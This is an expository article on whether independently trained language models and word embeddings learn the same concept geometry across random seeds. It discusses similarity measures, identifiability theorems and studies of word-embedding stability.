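# Do Retrained Language Models Learn the Same Concept Geometry? Evidence Across Random Seeds and Training Runs

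## What it means for two trained models to share a concept geometry

A language model represents words and sentences as lists of numbers, each a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The model's concept geometry is the arrangement of meanings in that space: which words lie close together, which directions correspond to a change of gender, tense or sentiment, and the angles between those directions. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks compute their outputs, use this geometry to understand and alter what models do, but they usually describe it for a single model. It takes experiments to find out whether a second model, trained in the same way on the same text, has the same geometry, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as "the same".

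### Seeds, embeddings and activations

A training run is one complete training of a model from the starting values of its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, chiefly the starting weights and the order of the training data. Two runs that differ only in their seed tend to end with very different weights but nearly equal performance. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from four random sets of starting weights, and the four reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Such similar accuracies don't show whether the networks learned the same features or four different sets that work equally well.

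The order of the data matters even when the starting weights are identical. Maiorca's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, describes experiments in which researchers copied a partly trained image network and finished training each copy with differently ordered and altered data. Error stayed low along the straight line between the copies' final weights only if the copies had shared about the first 3% of training for the small network ResNet-20, or about the first 20% for the larger ResNet-50.

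The points in a concept geometry can be embeddings or activations. An embedding is a list of numbers attached to a word, the same wherever the word occurs. An activation is the list of numbers a network produces at a given layer for a given input, so "bank" has different activations in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers often take activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

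### Concept directions and parallel structure

A concept direction is a direction in embedding or activation space along which one concept varies. The classic evidence for such directions is parallel structure, in which the same relation gives the same offset for different pairs of words. For example, the offset from king to queen roughly equals the offset from man to woman. This pattern is real but inconsistent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. Some concepts do not form a single direction. In some models, for instance, the days of the week lie on a circle.

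A two-dimensional toy model can illustrate most of what follows. In it, man is at (0, 0), woman at (0, 1), king at (2, 0) and queen at (2, 1). The gender offset is (0, 1), both from man to woman and from king to queen. The royalty offset is (2, 0), both from man to king and from woman to queen. The two directions are perpendicular.

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. One way to find them is to collect inputs with and without the concept, average the activations of each group, and subtract:

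v = mean(h with the concept) − mean(h without it)

The other common tool is a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property from an activation h. A linear probe computes a score w·h + b, and researchers take its weights w as the concept's direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives the usual reason for expecting the two tools to agree, which is that if each activation is a weighted sum of concept directions and different concepts barely interfere, a well-trained probe's weights point along its concept's direction.

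Both methods depend on the examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that other factors that co-occur with the concept in a finite dataset can contaminate the direction. In the toy model, suppose the female group holds woman once and queen twice, while the male group holds man twice and king once. The difference of means is then (2/3, 1), about 34 degrees away from the true gender direction, because the female group has a larger share of royal words. Two runs examined with different example sets could therefore seem to disagree even when their geometry is identical.

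Interpretability researchers use such directions as steering vectors, which they add to a model's activations to shift its output towards a concept. A steering vector is often just the difference of means. Steering is based on the idea, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, that a feature encoded by a single direction gives direct control over what the model generates. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that finds candidate directions without labelled examples. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then inspect the inputs that trigger each direction to guess what it stands for. One SAE direction in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it shifted the model's text towards the bridge.

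### Why interpretability needs an answer

Findings of this kind apply to other models only if the models are similar internally. Universality is the claim that different networks trained on similar data learn the same features and mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls it a fundamental premise of the field and argues that without it, efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed, since every network could have its own procedure for the same task.

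An explanation of one widely used model is worth having even if it fits no other, but it could not then be reused on other models or support claims about language models in general. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who trains a model on data about a disease and finds a circuit inside it (a group of components that together carry out a computation). According to the paper, the researcher should not treat the circuit as an account of the disease until it reappears under other initialisations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), detailed insights and the methods built on them may transfer more readily if models share fine-grained features as well as overall algorithms.

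Researchers have not settled how often trained models share a concept geometry. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) argues that the field has no coherent theory of when a finding about one model should hold in another. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers must show that a reported geometry is stable across seeds and training runs before they attribute it to anything more general than the run they studied, and that they rarely do.

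### Three grades of sameness

No two training runs produce the same activations for the same input, so a useful definition of sameness must allow for some differences. The usual approach is to choose a family of transformations and count two models as equivalent if a transformation in that family maps one model's space onto the other's. A function fitted to do this is called an alignment map. Three families of transformations are the most important.

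Two models can share a concept geometry up to a reordering of the axes, because the units in a layer have no natural order. Li and colleagues observe that shuffling the units, and shuffling the outgoing weights to match, gives a network that computes exactly the same function. Two runs that differ only in this way have the same units in a different order. In the toy model, reordering swaps the coordinates, so gender runs along the first axis instead of the second.

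Two models can be **equal up to a rotation** (reflections allowed). Rotating the toy model by 90 degrees turns (x, y) into (−y, x), which moves woman to (−1, 0), king to (0, 2) and queen to (−1, 2). The gender direction is now (−1, 0), perpendicular to the old one (cosine 0), but all distances and angles within the model are unchanged. Anyone who compared the two gender vectors number by number would wrongly conclude that the runs had nothing in common.

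There is good reason to expect differences of this kind. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that starting weights drawn from a bell curve favour no direction, so a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of possible training trajectories unchanged. In Maiorca's example, five autoencoders (networks that compress an input and rebuild it) trained separately on handwritten digits produced nearly the same clusters when he chose the best two-dimensional view for each one. The clusters fell out of alignment when he applied the first network's view to the other four. Some researchers now allow for rotation when they claim that features are universal. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that features are universal up to a rotation, not as literal directions.

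Two geometries can be **equal up to any invertible linear map**, which may stretch and slant the space as well as rotate it, but loses no information. For example, the shear that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y) leaves man at (0, 0) and king at (2, 0), but moves woman from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and queen from (2, 1) to (3, 1). The gender offset is now (1, 1) for both pairs and the royalty offset is still (2, 0), so the parallel structure is preserved. But the angle between gender and royalty falls from 90 degrees to 45.

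The shear also makes the two ways of finding a direction give different results. The difference of means for gender has moved to (1, 1), but the second coordinate alone still determines gender, so the probe's weights remain (0, 1). The two directions were identical in the original model and are now 45 degrees apart. Yao and colleagues state the general rule that, under a linear map A, a difference of means is multiplied by A, while probe weights are multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. The two rules coincide for a rotation but differ for most other maps.

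Researchers disagree about whether two geometries that differ only by an invertible linear map should count as the same. One argument for counting them as the same is that the next layer can undo the map, since multiplying the activations by A and the following weights by the inverse of A leaves the output unchanged. The final-layer activations of two language models with identical predictions can also differ, but only by such a map. Kornblith and colleagues object that training is sensitive to stretching, because gradient descent learns first along the directions of largest variance, and that networks from different seeds develop similar high-variance directions. A comparison that ignores all stretching misses that similarity. A researcher who has shown only that two runs match up to a linear map can claim that they share parallel offsets, but not that they share perpendicular concepts.

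Whether it makes sense to compare angles between two models can depend on where in the model the angles are measured. Inside an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, the model compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors. Yao and colleagues show that applying a linear map to the queries and a compensating map to the keys leaves a standard model's function unchanged, so the function does not determine the angles among keys. These maps do not change the residual stream, so this objection does not apply to angles measured there.

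Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, fitted maps between two independently trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The average error, as a share of the diameter of the space, was 0.219 for the best reordering, 0.150 for the best rotation with a change of scale, and 0.131 for the best linear map. More flexible maps should have lower error in any case, so the size of each drop is more informative than the drop itself. The rotation achieved nearly four fifths of the linear map's improvement over the reordering, which suggests that much of the difference between these two runs was a matter of orientation. No linear map removed the remaining error of 0.131. This is one pair of models, and an average over the whole space doesn't show how closely any single concept matched.

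### Measures and what they ignore

Most studies report a score instead of inspecting the maps. Let X and Y hold the activations of two runs for the same n inputs, with one row per input, one column per dimension, and each column centered to mean zero. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) catalogues dozens of measures, including the first five below.

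- **Nearest-neighbour overlap.** For each input i, list its k nearest neighbours in each run, N(i) and N′(i), and average |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / |N(i) ∪ N′(i)| over all inputs.
- **One-to-one matching.** Pair every column of X with a different column of Y so that the summed correlation is as large as possible, and report the average: (1/d) Σ corr(Xⱼ, Y₍π₍ⱼ₎₎), where π is the pairing.
- **Canonical correlation analysis (CCA).** Find the weights a and b that maximise corr(Xa, Yb), then repeat for further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and average the correlations.
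- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA).** Compute ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖), which scores how far two runs agree on which inputs are similar.
- **Procrustes distance.** Find the rotation Q that brings X closest to Y, and report what is left: min ‖XQ − Y‖. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (2023) first rescales both matrices so that overall size does not count.
- **Angles between subspaces.** Let the columns of U and V be perpendicular unit vectors that span a set of concept directions in each run. The cosines of the angles are the singular values of UᵀV (for single directions, simply the size of their cosine).

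The table shows how differently these behave in the toy model. Each entry compares the original with a copy changed by either the earlier shear or a 45-degree rotation. I use 45 degrees because a 90-degree rotation would carry axes onto axes.

| Measure | What it ignores | Copy turned by 45° | Sheared copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap (k = 2) | rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.67 |
| One-to-one matching | reordering, scaling | 0.67 | 0.95 |
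| CCA | any invertible linear map | 1 | 1 |
| CKA | rotation, uniform scaling | 1 | 0.83 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is best) | rotation | 0 | 0.90 |
| Angle between gender directions | scaling; a rotation only if both runs undergo it | 45° | 45° |

Only the rotated copy keeps the geometry, but one-to-one matching scores the sheared copy higher. CCA does not distinguish either copy from the original. The raw angle between the original's gender direction and the copy's is the same in both cases, so comparing directions directly across runs means little until an alignment map puts the runs into common coordinates.

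Kornblith and colleagues tested several measures on ten image networks that differed only in initialisation. They measured how often a layer's best match in another network was the corresponding layer. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with CKA and 1.4% with average CCA. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every measure did reasonably well, so the result doesn't show that CCA fails in general. It does illustrate a weakness they also proved, which is that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear map gives every full-rank pair of representations the same score when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

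### Why a high score can miss a concept

CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Kornblith and colleagues make this explicit by rewriting it in terms of principal components, the perpendicular directions of greatest variance. If run X has components with variances λᵢ and run Y has components with variances μⱼ, and cᵢⱼ is the correlation between their values across the inputs, then

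CKA = Σ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ²)

Suppose two runs match exactly on ten components of variance 10 but differ completely on an eleventh, of variance 1, that carries sentiment. CKA is then 1000/1001, or 0.999, even though the runs share nothing about sentiment. CCA weights the components equally and gives 0.91, which most readers would still take for strong agreement. Real networks can share a smaller proportion of their directions. In the 64-unit final pooling layer of their image networks, Kornblith and colleagues found a shared subspace of about ten dimensions, the number of classes the networks had learned to distinguish.

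A good alignment map does not guarantee that two models' concepts match. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) distinguish translation, where one model's activations can be mapped into the other's space, from concept consistency, where the two models' concepts match one to one. In their experiments with sparse autoencoders, success at one did not reliably lead to success at the other. A more convincing test of a concept is therefore to fit the alignment map on other inputs, use it to map the concept's direction into the second run's space, and measure the cosine similarity between the result and the direction found independently in that run.

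That cosine should be compared with what chance would produce. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average cosine of 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.044 at d = 512. A cosine of 0.3 between two runs is therefore nearly seven standard deviations above chance, even though it may look weak. For the same reason, a cosine near 0 is weak evidence that a model keeps two concepts apart. Lee and colleagues describe how critics weakened claims of perpendicular concepts by showing that random concepts are nearly perpendicular too. The formula assumes that all directions are equally likely. If most of the variance in a 512-dimensional model is in about 20 dimensions, directions drawn from its activations behave more like random directions in 20 dimensions, and the standard deviation rises to about 0.22.

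Chance levels for the other measures can be high. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 512-dimensional space typically contain a pair of directions, one from each, with a cosine of about 0.25. For pure noise with 512 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, the average squared CCA correlation is about 0.51 and CKA is about 0.34, while the overlap of ten nearest neighbours is only about 0.005. With 10,000 inputs, both CCA and CKA fall to about 0.05. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this inflation for CKA. A score is hard to interpret when a study reports neither its chance level nor the number of inputs.

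## What identical predictions do and do not fix about the geometry

Researchers disagree about whether two models that differ by an invertible linear map share a geometry. The question arises because a language model's predictions depend on its final layer only through inner products between hidden states and token unembedding vectors, and many changes to the geometry preserve those inner products. Two training runs could therefore produce identical predictions but different angles between the same two concepts.

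### A change that no prediction reveals

Let f(x) be the vector a model computes at its last layer for a context x, and let g(y) be the vector it stores for each token y (a word or a piece of one). The model scores each token by the inner product of the two vectors, then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, where the sum runs over all tokens y′:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

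Now take any invertible matrix M. Replace every context vector f(x) by Mf(x), and every token vector g(y) by M⁻ᵀg(y), where M⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of M. The new score is

(Mf(x))·(M⁻ᵀg(y)) = f(x)ᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀg(y) = f(x)·g(y)

Every score stays the same, so every probability and the training loss on any text also stay the same. For d = 512, M has 262,144 free entries. Rotations account for 130,816 of these, and stretching and slanting account for the rest.

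Suppose the four points of the toy model are token vectors, and some context has f(x) = (1, 3). Man, woman, king and queen then score 0, 3, 2 and 5, which gives queen a probability of about 84%. Applying the earlier shear to the context vector changes it to (4, 3). Applying the shear's inverse transpose to the token vectors moves king to (2, −2) and queen to (2, −1), and leaves man and woman where they were. The scores are still 0, 3, 2 and 5. The gender offset is still (0, 1) for both pairs, and the royalty offset is now (2, −2) for both pairs, but the angle between gender and royalty has increased from 90 to 135 degrees.

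Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, describe two further changes that leave predictions the same. Adding the same vector to every token vector changes all the scores for a context by the same amount, which doesn't affect the softmax output. And if the model adds a learned bias to each token's score, adjusting the biases can cancel the effect of adding the same vector to every context vector. Neither shift changes the offsets between vectors, so neither affects concept directions.

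Word2vec, a widely used method for training word embeddings, has the same linear symmetry. In its negative-sampling version, each word w has a vector v(w), and each word c has a second vector u(c) for when it appears as context. Training raises the inner product for pairs that occur together and lowers it for pairs drawn at random. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and random words c₁, c₂ and so on, the loss for one real pair is

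−log σ(v(w)·u(c)) − Σ log σ(−v(w)·u(cᵢ))

The loss depends on the vectors only through their inner products, so replacing v with Mv and u with M⁻ᵀu, for any invertible matrix M, doesn't change the loss. It can change the angles among the v vectors, which people who use word embeddings usually keep while discarding u. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine those angles, and whatever does must come from the starting weights or the course of training.

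### The converse

Under one condition, two models with identical predictions can differ at the final layer only by an invertible linear map. Roeder, Metz and Kingma proved this result, known as an identifiability theorem, in 2021. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) derives it as a special case of a broader theorem.

The condition, known as diversity, requires the context vectors to span all d dimensions. The differences g(y) − g(y₀) between the token vectors and the vector of one reference token y₀ must also span all d dimensions.

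The proof is short. Taking the log of a ratio of two probabilities removes the softmax denominator:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, has the same probabilities, then its right-hand side must have the same value. Choose d tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent, and make those vectors the columns of a matrix L. Let L′ hold the differences for the same tokens in the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every context, and since L is invertible,

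f(x) = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀf′(x)

A single matrix, M = L⁻ᵀL′ᵀ, therefore maps all of the second model's context vectors to the first model's. M must be invertible because the first model's context vectors span all d dimensions. For the inner products to match, M⁻ᵀ must map the second model's token differences to the first model's.

The proof does not depend on how either model computes f, so the theorem covers two models with different numbers of layers as well as two seeds, provided the models share a vocabulary and a final dimension. Lee and Kondor prove the corresponding result for raw inner-product scores, which covers word2vec because σ maps different scores to different probabilities.

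Diversity requires more tokens than dimensions, and language models easily have enough (GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens). Roeder and colleagues also argued that token vectors trained from random starting weights have essentially no chance of being exactly linearly dependent. The vectors can still be nearly dependent, which is a problem when two models' predictions only roughly agree.

### Why parallel offsets hold in all equivalent models or in none

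Marconato and colleagues ask which properties of one model must appear in every other model with the same output distribution. For parallel offsets between token vectors, the answer follows from a lemma that restates them in terms of predictions. Under diversity, the offset from king to queen is parallel to the offset from man to woman exactly when, for some non-zero constant β and in every context x,

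log [p(queen | x) / p(king | x)] = β · log [p(woman | x) / p(man | x)]

The offsets are equal when β is 1. The equation contains only probabilities, so two models with the same probabilities either both satisfy it or both fail it. There is no such equation for the angle between gender and royalty, which changed in the toy model while the probabilities stayed the same.

The equation is hard to satisfy because it has to hold in every context. In a passage about chess, for example, the odds of "queen" against "king" depend on the game and hardly at all on the odds of "woman" against "man". Real models can probably satisfy it only roughly, and much better for some pairs than for others, which would fit the uneven results of analogy tests.

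The main theorem of *All or None* drops the diversity assumption and allows the two models to have different dimensions. Suppose the token differences span only a plane in a three-dimensional space. A context vector's coordinate perpendicular to that plane doesn't affect the predictions, so it could be anything, including a nonlinear function of the other two coordinates. Marconato and colleagues therefore isolate the parts of the context and token vectors that contribute to the inner products. Two models have the same output distribution if and only if invertible linear maps relate these contributing parts, and the remaining parts can differ arbitrarily.

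Linear probeability is also an all-or-none property. If one model has it, so does every model with the same distribution, as long as the relevant directions lie in the contributing parts. Suppose we append the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text and measure the model's odds of "yes" against "no". Marconato and colleagues call the model linearly probeable for this question if a linear function of the text's own vector, computed before the question is added, reproduces those odds for every text.

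Without diversity, the theorem guarantees that parallel offsets appear in all equivalent models or in none only within the contributing part of the token vectors. Two offsets that are parallel in the whole space of one model need not be parallel in the whole space of an equivalent model. Large distortions outside the contributing part would dominate the directions of greatest variance, yet researchers regularly see parallel offsets when they plot those directions. Marconato and colleagues infer that the distortions must be small in practice. They suggest that diversity may hold at the dimensions people choose, or that the architecture and training algorithm may favour a small subset of the equivalent models. The theorem does not show which explanation is right. Nor does it explain why any model has parallel offsets, since it would also hold if none did.

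### Do the models recover human concepts?

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, propose an account of what equivalent models have in common. They assume that discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context and the next token. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the possible combinations of concept values. Under their conditions, next-token training leads to

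f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b

The context vector is then roughly a linear function of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader would assign to each combination of concepts. Liu and colleagues use this single relationship to explain concept offsets, steering vectors and linear probes.

The matrix A equals L⁻ᵀK, where L again holds the model's own token differences and K holds the differences p(cᵢ | y) − p(cᵢ | y₀), which depend on the language and not on the model. Retraining with a new seed can change L but not K. Two runs would therefore encode the same concept probabilities in coordinates that differ by a linear map, as the identifiability theorem also implies. This account gives the shared content a human meaning but does not constrain the angles any further.

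Taken together, the conditions look fairly strong, although Liu and colleagues describe them as mild. The context and next token must almost determine the combination of concepts, and switching between the tokens used in the proof must barely change the probabilities of the concepts, with or without the context. Twenty yes-or-no concepts also have over a million combinations, while f(x) has at most some thousands of dimensions, so A has to merge a great many combinations. The equation alone does not guarantee that a linear probe could recover any particular concept.

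### When predictions are only nearly equal

The identifiability theorems assume exactly equal distributions, which two training runs practically never reach (the PolyPythias, small language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, let researchers measure the gap). Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether nearly equal distributions at least guarantee nearly equivalent geometry. They began with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over contexts of

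Σ p(y | x) · log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

They proved that no KL divergence above zero is small enough to guarantee that a linear map relates two models' representations. Their counterexample is easiest to picture in two dimensions. In the first model, the token vectors are arranged around a circle, and a cluster of context vectors points towards each one. The second model has the same arrangement, but the tokens and their clusters are in a different order around the circle. Both models make the same top prediction for each context, but their second choices differ because each cluster is now next to different tokens. For some reorderings, no linear map carries one arrangement onto the other.

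Lengthening the token vectors makes both models more confident. The less likely tokens then have so little probability that the models' disagreement about them adds very little to the KL divergence, even though the context vectors stay the same. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length grew from 3 to 18. The average CCA correlation, which would be 1 for linearly equivalent models, never rose above 0.001.

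Nielsen and colleagues also found a milder form of this in trained networks. They retrained an image classifier with a two-dimensional final layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one run, and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18 but an average CCA correlation of only 0.55. Their KL divergence was about 1.13, which is not small, so this pair shows that equally good models can differ in geometry, but doesn't show this for models with nearly identical predictions. A two-dimensional layer also largely forces the ten classes into a ring, a constraint that language models don't have.

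It is unclear how much the counterexample matters for language models. Text often leaves several continuations open, so a model that put nearly all its probability on one token would have a higher training loss. But Nielsen and colleagues point out that only a few next tokens are plausible in many contexts. Tens of thousands of others have negligible probability, and the KL divergence barely constrains how the model arranges its vectors relative to those tokens.

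Nielsen and colleagues' positive result uses a stricter distance between distributions. Roughly, it rescales each model's log-probabilities, measures how much the difference between the two models varies across inputs and across labels, and takes the worst case. If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the models' d-dimensional representations, measured from 0 to 1, is at most 2dε. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2d). This threshold is 0.25 for the CIFAR-10 networks, whose distance was about 1.55, and less than 0.001 for a 512-dimensional model. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose. In a separate experiment on synthetic data, with up to twenty seeds at each width, wider networks had closer distributions and more similar representations, so large models may have more similar representations than the bound suggests.

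Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, later found a simpler distance that gives a guarantee. They centre each context's scores to mean zero and take D², the average squared difference between the two models' lists of scores. Then

average CCA ≥ 1 − D² / (d·μ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's scores along the weakest of the d directions in which they vary. A direction that hardly affects any score makes μ tiny and the guarantee empty. Lee and Kondor's approximate theorem has a similar weakness, since its error depends on how close the token vectors are to being linearly dependent. Both results suggest that a concept with little influence on the next token could differ between runs even when the rest of the geometry matches.

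The 2026 paper extends the guarantee to individual concepts. If a linear probe recovers a concept's probabilities exactly from one model, the best linear probe on the other model has an error at most proportional to D².

A small KL divergence does limit D² if one of the models gives every token a probability of at least some floor τ. The bound is tighter when both models do:

D² ≤ (4(log τ)² / τ) · KL

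With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Even with a KL divergence of 0.01, the bound would allow a D² of more than 230,000. Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the distribution that produced the text, so low training loss gives no useful guarantee through this bound.

To test the practical difference, Nielsen and colleagues trained student networks to imitate a teacher, either by minimising the KL divergence from the teacher or by matching its scores. On synthetic data both kinds of student reached 99.9% accuracy, but their average CCA correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the score-matching students. On bird images, linear probes for attributes such as crest colour were only slightly more accurate than chance (3%) when applied to the KL students.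 With the better kind of score-matching student, probe accuracy came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's.

On both of these datasets, the score-matching students also ended with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it. This complicates the comparison, because the score-matching students may simply have imitated their teachers better. Still, the KL students for the bird images classified species well, so it is striking that they lost the attributes.

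### Does normalisation leave only rotations?

These results concern the final representation, but interpretability researchers mostly take concept directions from earlier layers. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) call identifiability for those layers an open problem. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) offer a partial substitute for an identifiability result. For each word, they study the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They report that a rotation maps these directions between different models nearly as well as the best linear map does.

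They first ask whether the angles within a single model mean anything. If every block of a transformer read the residual stream linearly, the neighbouring weights could undo any invertible M, and the angles would be an accident of the coordinates. But the blocks in the language models they study read the stream through a normalisation step. A common version, RMSNorm, rescales every vector h to the same length:

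n(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

For M to go unnoticed, the weights that follow must be able to compensate for it after this step, so there must be a matrix T with n(Mh) = T·n(h) for every non-zero h. Rearranging gives

M⁻¹Th = (‖h‖ / ‖Mh‖) · h

The matrix M⁻¹T therefore sends every vector to a multiple of itself. A linear map can do that only if the multiple is the same for all vectors, so M must change every length by the same factor, which makes it a rotation combined with a uniform change of scale. The toy model's shear does not meet this condition because it stretches woman from length 1 to 1.41 but leaves king at length 2. Normalisation would then divide the two vectors by factors that no later matrix could correct for.

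LayerNorm, an older normalization method, first subtracts the average of a vector's entries, so adding any constant to all the entries also leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Murphy and Brostow show that this shift doesn't affect the word directions they compare.

Normalisation at the final layer also strengthens the identifiability theorem. In a model that ends in RMSNorm, every context vector has length √d if the learned gains are counted as part of the token vectors. If two such models made exactly the same predictions, the matrix mapping one model's context vectors to the other's would have to preserve the length of every vector. With at least d(d + 1)/2 sufficiently varied contexts, only a rotation can do this. The result again requires exactly equal predictions, which separate training runs don't produce.

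Murphy and Brostow acknowledge that normalisation constrains each model separately and so does not by itself imply that two independently trained models differ only by a rotation. With normalisation, stretching a given model's residual stream changes what that model computes. But a second training run produces a model that computes a slightly different function, and the argument does not rule out different angles in that model.

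They also trained small image transformers with LayerNorm and others with Dynamic Tanh, which replaces normalisation by squashing each entry of a vector separately. If normalisation explained why rotations work, rotations should have done worse, relative to the best linear map, in the networks without it, but they did not. However, the only linear changes that Dynamic Tanh permits are reorderings and sign flips of the axes, up to scale, and these are also rotations or reflections. The test therefore cannot separate normalisation from other explanations.

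Two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation and a uniform scaling exactly when all their pairwise inner products agree up to a common factor. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models trained on the same world learn the same relations among concepts, which would make the inner products agree in this way. This comes close to assuming the similarity it is meant to explain, and they leave testing it to future work.

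## Word embeddings trained twice on the same text

Word embeddings take so little compute to train that researchers can retrain them hundreds of times, which makes them useful for studying how a new seed changes a geometry that the training loss doesn't fully determine. Two runs on the same text agree fairly well on broad relations, but much less well on which words are closest to a given word.

Most of the evidence concerns three methods. Skip-gram is the version of word2vec that learns to predict the words around a given word. GloVe first counts how often each pair of words occurs close together, then fits vectors whose inner products, plus a bias for each word, approximate the logarithms of the counts. fastText works like skip-gram but builds each word's vector by adding vectors for the letter sequences in the word.

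### Equal scores from different answers

Tian, Kulkarni and colleagues (2016), in *On the Convergent Properties of Word Embedding Methods*, trained GloVe and skip-gram twice each on about 6 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and news. All four embeddings had 300 dimensions and a vocabulary of 400,000 words. The second run of each method used new starting weights and a new order of text, so the results don't separate the effects of these two changes.

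| Comparison of the two runs | GloVe | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy accuracy, run 1 and run 2 | 74.02%, 74.01% | 65.83%, 65.72% |
| Agreement on analogy answers (α) | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| One-to-one matching, mean correlation | 0.216 | 0.195 |
| CCA, mean correlation | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The accuracies are almost identical, but each run correctly answered some questions that the other missed, and these differences nearly cancel in the total. For "London : England, Madrid : ?", the first GloVe run gave "Spain" and the second gave "Ronaldo", presumably because the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo played for Real Madrid. For "bad : worst, slow : ?", the first gave "slowest" and the second gave "pace". The second run was right on other questions, such as "brothers : sisters, grandson : ?", where it gave "granddaughter" and the first gave "niece".

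The agreement score is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so it is not the percentage of matching answers. If Tian and colleagues compared the words given as answers, chance agreement would be tiny, and 0.89 would mean that the GloVe runs differed on roughly one question in nine. If they compared only whether each answer was right or wrong, 0.89 would mean that the runs differed on about one in 24.

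### How much of the mismatch is rotation

Tian and colleagues took one-to-one matching from earlier work on image networks. The mean correlation it gave for the two GloVe runs, 0.216, is almost no evidence that their geometries differ, because rotation alone could produce an even lower score. Suppose one run were an exact copy of the other, rotated at random, and the word vectors varied equally in all 300 directions. The correlations between axes would then have a standard deviation of 1/√300, or 0.058, and the best pairing would average only about 0.16.

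CCA is more informative here because it ignores rotation. With 400,000 words, pure noise would score only about 0.03, so GloVe's 0.74 reflects a great deal of shared structure. The shortfall from 1 is disagreement that no linear map could remove. GloVe's 200 best-matched pairs of directions were almost perfectly correlated, so the disagreement was concentrated in the remaining 100, whose correlations would average perhaps 0.2 to 0.3. Those 100 may account for little of the variation between words, because CCA counts all directions equally, however much words vary along them.

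Tian and colleagues also suggest that CCA scores rise with agreement on analogies, since GloVe scored higher on both. But they compared only two methods, which is too few to establish much of a relationship. A CCA score also can't show whether the angles between word vectors are the same across runs.

### Which words keep their neighbours

Other researchers compared runs by listing the words closest to a given word, which avoids the need for an alignment map. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, defined a word's stability as the share of its ten nearest neighbours that two embeddings have in common. Three word2vec runs on arts articles from the New York Times gave "international" a stability of 40%. All three lists included "metropolitan" and "national", but only one had "glimmerglass" and only one had "chicago".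 (On the neighbour overlap defined earlier, that would be 0.25.)

Their main experiment covered 2,521 words that occurred in all seven of their text collections: five sections of the New York Times, those sections combined, and proceedings of the European Parliament. They trained word2vec and GloVe five times in each setting, with 50 to 800 dimensions. They also included PPMI, which compresses a table of word associations and has no random component. They then used a regression to predict each word's stability from properties of the word, the text and the method.

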